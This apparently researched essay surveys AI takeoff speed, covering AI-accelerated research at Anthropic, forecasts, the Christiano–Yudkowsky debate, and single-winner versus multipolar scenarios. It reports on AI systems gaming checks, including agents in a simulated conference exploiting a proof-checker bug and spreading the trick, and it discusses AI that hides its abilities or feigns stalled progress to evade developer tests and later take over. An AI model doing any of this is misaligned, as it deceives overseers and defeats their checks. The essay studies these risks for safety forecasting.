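Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about the same rate as before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the speed-up may need to be about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. That would achieve far more than hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

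Each step magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table applies her first two steps to the range of paces that METR considers possible. It assumes that better algorithms previously accounted for between half and two-thirds of progress, and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall pace, compared with before | How much faster algorithms must improve | How much faster researchers must work |
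|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Using the 1.4 that METR found for all developers gives a result close to the 2.5 that Kwa derived from lines of code. The tenfold figure therefore depends heavily on METR's central estimate.

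It also depends on how well researchers can replace chips, and Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers to that question. Cotra's square root assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity were two, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would require speeding up researchers by a factor of about 4.7, instead of 6.25. If it were a half, even an infinite speed-up would not be enough. So if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, a shortage of chips for experiments cannot yet be holding research back as much as the lower of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies. That would remove one of the better reasons for expecting the feedback loop to stay weak.

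### How the forecasters reacted

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. For a while that looked too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The scenario predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. AI was helping AI research less than the scenario had predicted for that point.

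By November the group thought that this last measure was five months ahead of schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of crediting AI with 80 per cent of a 90 per cent increase in speed. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4 per cent chance.

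They then forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They tried several methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
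| Extend the growing effect of each extra point of capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, and keep only runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters who took part now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

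The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use the same staff reports or the same METR estimate, and an error in either would shift all the dates that rely on it. The February date is the weakest because it comes from a model that had just failed badly, and only from the few runs that happened to match the new figure. When the group also required those runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. The group investigated why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

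Still, some people had said in advance that evidence of this kind would matter to them. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that a productivity boost much larger than he expected would substantially shorten his forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz reports in a later post that Christiano, who had argued since 2018 for a smooth takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. This is consistent with Christiano's earlier argument, since a smooth curve can be very steep.

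### Tasks, judgement and diminishing returns

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced. In a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil means an explosion that produces something like ten years of progress in six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. METR's assessment cannot show whether better software alone could cause such an explosion, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

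Other sceptics doubt that AI can take over the part of research that matters most. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes automating tasks from automating a process. For instance, a company could hand AI every task on a project's list and still need people to decide what belongs on the list and to notice when a result is too good to be true. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering that large training runs require. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't produce models that are dramatically different in nature.

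Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI research, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, the company argues, each person will be able to direct much more work. That is true, but if people still have to do even a tenth of the work, the speed-up can never exceed tenfold. Cotra estimates that the current speed-up is tenfold. If she is right, people's remaining share must already be small, and researchers cannot get much faster unless AI takes over some of the judgement.

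Diminishing returns are a different problem, because they apply even to fully automated research. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of recursive self-improvement partly for this reason, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also stress diminishing returns. The rough figures that Cunningham and colleagues used show how severe they could be. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have each been tripling every year, and the return to research is about one. For efficiency to grow ninefold a year instead, research effort must also grow ninefold. Chips still only triple, so under Cotra's square-root rule effective labour must grow 27-fold. Hiring supplies a factor of three, so AI has to supply a factor of nine. A speed-up that began at fourfold would therefore have to reach 36-fold a year later to keep algorithms improving at twice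 their old pace.

This demanding requirement explains how AI could help researchers more every month while progress barely accelerated. AI may still meet it. If Anthropic's staff really have gone from a fourfold to a twelvefold speed-up in about half a year, they have kept pace so far, but both numbers are self-reports of the kind that proved wrong in METR's trial.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

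The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said until recently that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects it by 2030, largely because of what AI has done in mathematics. AI has improved fastest in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and he thinks AI research is one of them.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives three examples of what a computer could check: how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which is already the basis of most training; how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game; and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements found on a narrow measure are often useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to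 translate text, and it proved just as good at generating images. For this reason, Patel expects AI that is good only at AI research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, while accepting that current AI is worse than people at almost everything.

In a reply to Patel on X, Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to define the measure so that a model cannot game it. She considers this most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers with a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered text better and generated more synthetic text, neither of which requires expertise outside machine learning.

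His answer makes it more plausible that AI could do this work, but it doesn't fully answer Wu's point about measures. The useless tests that models designed for METR suggest that they are still poor at designing them. Patel's comparison with mathematics also leaves out how little a failed attempt at a proof costs. An idea for training a very large model may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works, and no company can afford a thousand of those. The comparison is therefore most convincing for ideas that researchers can test on small models.

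### A faster pace or a steepening one

Anthropic is probably improving its models faster than before, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. People still choose the direction of the research, and AI cannot do the most important parts of it alone. An acceleration that starts this early does not fit the idea that progress surges only once a system reaches AGI.

Whether a surge follows depends on whether the pace keeps rising. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, it will make six years' worth of progress by the old standard in the next three years. If the pace doubles every year, it will make about twenty years' worth. If Nostalgebraist's explanation is right, the pace should stay roughly steady, as OpenAI's did after its own acceleration. If the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, the pace should keep rising, though growth in chips and staff could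 also cause that.

One year of faster progress is too short a record to distinguish between these possibilities. After another six months, the two paths would be only about 3 points apart on Anthropic's index, but after a year the gap would be about 12 points, roughly twice the margin by which Mythos Preview beat the old trend. The index could therefore give a fairly clear answer by the end of 2027, if its tests are still hard enough to show the difference. METR warns that Anthropic's models are already running out of room to improve on many of them. The index also covers mostly well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on those tracks real-world ability, so even a clear acceleration on the index could reflect faster progress in only some kinds of work.

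## What would a gradual takeoff look like, and would it be safer?

Progress that keeps speeding up can still count as gradual, depending on the test. The best-known test comes from Christiano's 2018 essay, in which he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

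An economy that doubles in T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year, which gives:

| Output doubles in | Growth per year | Years of growth at today's pace in each year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (today) | 2.8% | 1 |
| 8 years | 9% | 3 |
| 4 years | 19% | 6 |
| 2 years | 41% | 12.5 |
| 1 year | 100% | 25 |

The "slow" takeoff is therefore extremely fast by ordinary standards. If output doubled between 2030 and 2034, and doubled again in 2035, the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, even though five years would have brought as much growth as fifty years at today's pace.

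A takeoff could pass the test even if people had lost control or died. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the one-year doubling would count even if AI systems had killed everyone and were measuring their own output. The test only requires that several years of very unusual growth come before that doubling, and people could hardly miss such growth.

Christiano expects those years because someone can usually build a slightly worse version of a useful thing a little earlier, and the worse version is still useful. So before AI can double the economy in a year, somewhat weaker AI should be able to double it in four years.

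### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disputed

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed at length. Christiano argued that a gradual takeoff was more likely, but still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human level to vast superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

Two of Yudkowsky's objections to the forecast about output would apply even if AI itself improved smoothly. One is that regulation would delay the harmless early signs of powerful AI without delaying the catastrophe, because an AI that seizes power doesn't need government approval. AI may learn to drive well some years before it can take over the world, but governments may take longer than that to allow it on the roads. Yudkowsky has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving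 car.

His other objection is that AI systems may hide what they can do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would let it win, its best plan may be to spend a year acting less intelligent than it is. The economy would grow less during that year than the AI's real abilities allowed, and then everything would change at once.

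Yudkowsky also doubted that smooth progress would look smooth to people living through it. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year, but researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Historians could later draw a regular curve through both years, but that curve would have helped people at the time only if they already knew what to plot.

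In much of the rest of the debate, each side offered its own comparisons. Yudkowsky chose nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Christiano chose the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers and ships. The answer depends largely on which examples are chosen, and the examples can be disputed. AI Impacts found that chess programs did improve smoothly, but one of the largest jumps in its study was in the size of ships.

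Yudkowsky has a better argument, which is that past growth rates are a poor guide once the researchers themselves change. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every eighteen months, a pace that reflected how fast human engineers think. If minds a million times faster did the same work, and it required only thinking, the next doubling would take 47 seconds. In practice it would take longer because someone still has to build and run the factories, but the example still supports his point. Christiano accepts this point, and replies that AI that speeds up research a little will come before AI that speeds it up enormously.

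If Christiano is right, the years before superintelligence would bring conspicuous economic change and time to test systems slightly below human level, and many companies and governments would have some influence but none would be in control. If Yudkowsky is right, the economy could look ordinary until shortly before then, while most experts still thought transformative AI was thirty years away.

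So far each has been partly right. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. But people have had plenty of warning. Cotra notes in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that even those who doubt the extreme risks now often expect AGI within five or ten years. The disagreement has moved from when AGI will arrive to what happens afterwards.

### A smooth model with a steep end

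Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model measures takeoff in computing power rather than economic output. His best guess was that going from AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that effective computing power has recently grown about tenfold a year. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times more computing power per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times more on them, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down. At a steady tenfold a year, Davidson's four steps would take four years.

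But AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks can also help with the research, so the pace should rise along the way. A simple calculation gives a rough limit on how much. Suppose that AI's share of the work behind this growth rises evenly from 20 to 100 per cent over the four steps, and that AI does its share instantly. The time each step takes then depends only on the work left for people:

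| Share of the work AI can do | Average share left for people | Time for this tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40% | 70% | 8.4 months |
| 40 to 60% | 50% | 6 months |
| 60 to 80% | 30% | 3.6 months |
| 80 to 100% | 10% | 1.2 months |

The whole takeoff lasts about 19 months, and the last step takes about five weeks. A real takeoff should take longer, because AI needs time and chips to do its share, and factories don't speed up as easily as software. The 10,000-fold gap is also very uncertain, and if it were only a hundredfold, all these times would halve. Although the calculation assumes that AI takes over the work at an even rate with each gain in computing power, the process ends about seven times as fast as it began.

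### Four routes past AGI

*From AGI to ASI* asks what could happen after AGI, whenever it arrives. Genewein and colleagues count a system as AGI if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They set an unusually high bar for superintelligence. It must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They see four ways to get from one to the other:

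| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | How much extra ability each increase brings |
| New methods | Researchers find something better than today's way of training large networks | Discoveries are very hard to predict |
| Groups of AI systems | Many human-level systems divide up work, as people do in companies and markets | Which problems groups solve better than individuals |
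| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research | Whether the feedback explodes or dies out |

Developers can follow all four at once, and progress on one may help the others. The threshold picture relies almost entirely on the last.

The group route differs most from that picture, because no single system has to be much cleverer than a person. If a company can run a thousand human-level systems today and effective computing power grows tenfold a year, it can run a million in three years. These systems could work without rest and directly share what they learn. It is unclear whether together they would amount to a superintelligence. Tadepalli's objection about first-year students applies here too, since a million average minds may never have the idea that one exceptional mind would. Group superintelligence seems much more plausible for work that divides easily into parts, such as searching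 software for security flaws, than for work that depends on one insight.

Genewein and colleagues also consider what would happen if the best models stopped improving. They estimate that better chips and software would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can afford now, such as a large automated search for a mathematical proof. Society could therefore keep changing for a decade even if AI gained no new abilities.

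Each route could slow if developers run short of data, money or energy, or if governments deliberately hold AI back. The report also suggests a possible "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If new concepts have to come from experiments, progress would depend partly on how fast chemicals react and organisms grow. That might cap each individual system but leave the group route open.

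They worry less about research getting harder. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if the number of AI researchers a company could run for the same money grew tenfold a year, it would be 18 times as large after about fifteen months. The comparison leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates suggest that a shortage of them could still leave many of those AI researchers with little to do.

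Genewein and colleagues conclude that if progress keeps accelerating, "a series of transformative societal changes" may describe the future better than a single large step at AGI. They give no probabilities for the four possible routes, but their account shows that human level need not be a special point on any of them. The first AGI by their definition would be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are.

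### Waiting for people and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be the slowest part of the process, lagging decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but were still normal technologies in their sense. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

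Suppose, for example, that a company releases an AI that diagnoses patients better than most doctors. Regulators have to approve it, insurers have to decide who pays for its errors, and hospitals have to reorganise their staff around it. If each step takes three years and they must happen one after another, patients wait nine years, and a model that is ten times better does little to shorten the wait.

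In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and include recursive self-improvement among the subjects that need better evidence. But they still hold that the speed at which people and organisations change limits social transformation more than AI's capabilities do, and they disagree with those they call technological determinists, who think superintelligence would overcome such limits. The three authors regard alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as only one defence among many. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, or society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

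They are probably right about hospitals, courts and schools, but their argument is weaker for AI research and hacking, which matter most to the threshold picture. An AI company can use its own model for research the day it finishes training, without waiting for any outside institution, and METR's assessment suggests that this is already speeding up Anthropic. An AI that breaks into computer networks doesn't wait for approval either. Slow adoption could make a takeoff feel more sudden to the public, because AI would change few people's lives while improving quickly inside a handful of companies. In his point about self-driving cars, Yudkowsky also starts from slow institutions but draws the opposite conclusion about safety.

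Cotra proposes a measure that could help settle who is right. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop physical technology, such as batteries, robots, materials and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, would these fields then make each calendar year?

Takeoff speed can be measured by how many years of progress, at the earlier pace, happen in one calendar year. If the number is about one, there has been no takeoff in any sense that matters. If it is ten, an army that takes five years to buy a new weapon will receive something fifty years out of date. On the fast view, the number stays low for some months, then centuries of progress happen within months or even days. On the slow view, it rises earlier and more steadily, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years.

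The yardstick avoids arguments about what counts as superintelligence and measures something directly relevant to military power. But if the fast view is right, it would give almost no warning until very late, so it is more useful for stating the disagreement than as an alarm. It also explains why someone might want to slow AI down without hoping to stop it. Cotra, for example, would welcome a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

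### Learning from each system

OpenAI bases its approach to safety on the gradual picture. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it used to see AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expects the first AGI to be one in a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last.

The change matters because the two pictures imply opposite behaviour. If AGI arrives in a jump, today's systems are useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and see what goes wrong. OpenAI therefore concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But it says it may restrict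 a risky model to trusted users or release only the tools the model has developed.

Google DeepMind relies on a similar assumption in its April 2025 safety plan. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company expects progress to be "locally continuous", without huge jumps between one system and the next. In the same plan, it accepts that AI may automate AI research and that very powerful systems could arrive by 2030.

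*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a researcher at MIRI, points out that "continuous" means only that progress follows its earlier trend, which may be very steep. OpenAI itself expects AGI to transform the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, starting within a few years. People could predict such an upheaval and still be unable to manage it.

OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help to solve alignment. The reply's other main objection is that AI capable of this may also be capable of causing a global catastrophe, and nobody knows which ability will come first or how far apart they will be. Even if progress is smooth, either could come first. Not knowing the order doesn't oblige anyone to find out by building the system, because some experiments are too dangerous to run.

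OpenAI's argument still contains something important. Releasing a system does reveal faults that nobody predicted, and learning from a nearly identical system is better than learning from a very different one. The reply doesn't refute this. It shows that the benefit depends on speed, which can be put as a formula. If developers need F months to find and fix a fault, and capability doubles every d months, then by the time they finish, the newest systems are

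2^(F/d)

times as capable as the one they fixed. Suppose F is six months. If capability doubles once a year, the newest systems are 1.4 times as capable, and the fix will probably still work. If it doubles every two months, they are 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. All three curves are equally smooth.

### What continuity buys

In *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 post, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that continuous progress in AI guarantees intermediate systems before the most dangerous ones. An AI that tries to deceive people and does it badly would appear before one that can deceive everyone. There would also be an AI that is superhuman in some field but still hopeless at planning a takeover before there is one that can defeat humanity.

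These systems give people more than one attempt at alignment. They also let developers work in steps, aligning a system about as capable as themselves and then using it to help align a slightly stronger one. Kulveit imagines a developer who regularly tests a model during training on tasks that would reveal deception. If progress is continuous, the model cannot go from being very bad at deception to killing everyone in a single training step. The developer should see the scores rise and can then slow down or stop. Early, clumsy attempts at deception would also convince many people who are unmoved by theoretical arguments that the danger is real.

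Everything in this example depends on someone noticing and then acting. A commenter on the post imagines a new algorithm that takes an AI from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, and doubts that the continuity of this change would help anyone. Kulveit replies that the developer would still be choosing to continue the training run, and could have automatic checks that halt it near human level. The commenter thinks even two years would probably be wasted, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause. As another commenter points out, continuity stops mattering once the change happens faster than people can observe, decide and respond.

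The checks could also fail. A misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level. Kulveit's argument implies that early systems would be bad at pretending, so developers would catch some of them. Yudkowsky answers that a system that knows it would be caught won't try. Both can be true of different systems, in which case developers would learn a lot from the reckless ones but nothing from the more dangerous, patient ones.

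Another weakness of automated tests is that cheating can look like progress, as Genewein and colleagues illustrate with an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A developer who looked only at the scores would have seen excellent progress. The experiment also illustrates what Kulveit hopes for, because the agents cheated in a simulation, where researchers could study how it happened and what might have prevented it.

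Kulveit says a gradual takeoff is not necessarily safe. He can imagine people aligning individual human-level systems almost perfectly and still ending up powerless, in a world they no longer understand. He also thinks a gradual takeoff would make politics stranger than a sudden one would. If superintelligence arrived overnight, the governments facing it would be much like today's, but if it came after several years of upheaval, plans that rely on today's laws, alliances and public opinion might be out of date before anyone needed them.

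So continuity helps most when early failures are visible, developers have time to learn from them, and developers can slow down when they see something alarming. By late 2026 Christiano had come to doubt the last two conditions.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview he gave as a private citizen (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk of an AI takeover within the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He would put it significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without serious precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

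These figures are Christiano's own rough judgements. He has spent years arguing against sudden jumps, so the figures don't come from a belief in one. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano was influenced by METR's assessment of Anthropic and by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

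His forecast also shows a weakness in the test he proposed in 2018. Suppose superintelligence arrived in 2027, but factories and customers took time to respond, and world output grew by 3 per cent that year, 10 per cent in 2028, 30 per cent in 2029 and 50 per cent in 2030. Output would have more than doubled in four years without doubling in any single year. The takeoff would count as gradual under his test, although people might have lost control in its first year, while growth was still normal.

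Kulveit expects the main advantage of continuity to be the chance to slow down, but Christiano thinks the companies have made slowing down very hard for themselves. If they developed superintelligence and then paused for safety, a rival could steal the model or its methods and carry on. Constantin reports Christiano saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. Christiano therefore wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms immediately, until they can protect them, though he admits that few people share this view. He thinks better security would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve, which could take the whole year in which he gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving.

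## What if several developers and many AI systems get there together?

Christiano's fear of theft assumes that some rival is close enough to carry on from a stolen model, whereas the threshold picture assumes that the first developer to cross will be too far ahead for any rival to matter. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to his chapter on the subject, also explains his term "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. A developer could have the advantage without forming a singleton, but Bostrom thinks an AI with the advantage would be more likely to form one than a group of people would.

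### Head starts and takeoffs

For one project to win, its head start has to be long compared with the takeoff. A leader that is six months ahead and takes a week to go from AGI to superintelligence will finish before anyone else starts. If the transition takes ten years, its rivals will be close behind throughout. In the historical races Bostrom considered, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead, so his argument depends heavily on a fast takeoff.

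Suppose a leader is three months ahead of its only rival at today's pace of progress. Now suppose that a developer's research speeds up tenfold once its AI reaches a certain level.

| What happens | Leader's advantage, in years of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 0.25 | 3 months |
| The leader speeds up, and the rival follows three months later | 2.5 | 3 months |
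| Both speed up at the same moment | 0.25 | 9 days |

In the second row, the leader makes two and a half years' worth of progress before its rival speeds up. From then on they move at the same pace, so the rival stays three months behind on the calendar. An army whose technology is two and a half years out of date can still fight, so even this lead may not be decisive. But with a hundredfold speed-up, the same three months would produce 25 years' worth of progress. The third row applies if the leader sells or leaks its AI before getting much use out of it.

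In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single winner could emerge even from a takeoff that lasted years. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough to dominate the world since the Industrial Revolution. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and he considered leads of that length common.

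Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind behind both cars provides 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Published research provides the same share of a typical developer's progress. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. The exception is a leader that produces much of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start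 would probably gain a decisive advantage.

A takeoff that keeps accelerating also favours the leader. In the 19-month takeoff calculated earlier from Davidson's model, a leader three months ahead of a rival on the same path has about 2.3 times the rival's effective computing power when the rival enters the takeoff. When the leader finishes, it has about 30 times as much as the rival, because the last steps are so short.

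Christiano contributed a dissenting section to Grace's guide. He argues that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter replied that the team would not have to outproduce everyone if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others made. Christiano thought governments were much more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. However, the gain required shrinks as the budget grows, so a company that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same total.

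Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even if an actor with level-30 AI could dominate rivals at level 15, it doesn't follow that it could dominate rivals at level 29. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who think military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Even if a very capable AI designed those weapons, someone would still have to manufacture them.

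### Three pictures without a single winner

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length whether one AI project could outgrow everyone else. Hanson doubted it, and *Superintelligence 6* notes that he criticised Bostrom's book on the same grounds, finding it implausible that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. On this view, the whole economy speeds up. A company that invents a better way to design chips sells the chips to its competitors, hires their staff and loses some of its own, and everyone's progress depends on everyone else's.

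The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different structure, called Comprehensive AI Services, in 2019. He expects superintelligent abilities to come from many services working together, each limited to one task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. One service might design a drug, another predict its side effects and a third plan the clinical trial. Together they would develop drugs better than any pharmaceutical company, without any of them needing a plan to control the world.

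In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AGI itself. They suggest that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that are each too narrow to count as AGI. They call this patchwork AGI. For example, a network can analyse a company's finances even if none of its agents can do so alone. One agent divides up the work, a second finds the company's filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report.

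They expect this mainly because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialized models might still cost slightly less. Shared standards that let agents find and hire one another would then matter as much as the skill of any single agent.

| Picture | What surpasses people | What people would notice |
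|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's single winner | One project | A leader pulling away, unless it hides its progress |
| Hanson | The whole economy | Faster growth in many industries at once |
| Drexler | A large set of services | Superhuman results in one field after another |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A network of agents | Groups of agents doing jobs that no member can do alone |

A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, and people might not recognise it at once. It could include human specialists who do the physical work or fill in a missing skill, while AI agents set the goals. A multipolar takeoff could also be sudden. If thousands of capable agents already exist and somebody releases much better software for dividing work among them, their combined abilities could jump overnight.

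The evidence so far does not fully fit any of these pictures. The economy-wide growth Hanson described has not arrived, while a few companies have improved their models very quickly. Drexler's narrow services don't describe today's leading models well, since the same model can write code, prove theorems and draft contracts. Tomašev and colleagues relied partly on the weakness of individual agents, most of which could not complete software tasks longer than three hours. A year later, METR found public models with time horizons of up to 27 hours, so a single agent can now do many jobs that would have needed a team. Tomašev and colleagues' point about cost is still a good one, because a company with access to the best model has little reason to use it for sorting invoices.

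### How long are the leads?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, provide one measure of how quickly other developers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and that lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

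Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's general index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

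Public benchmarks may understate how far the followers are behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks probably measure real ability better.

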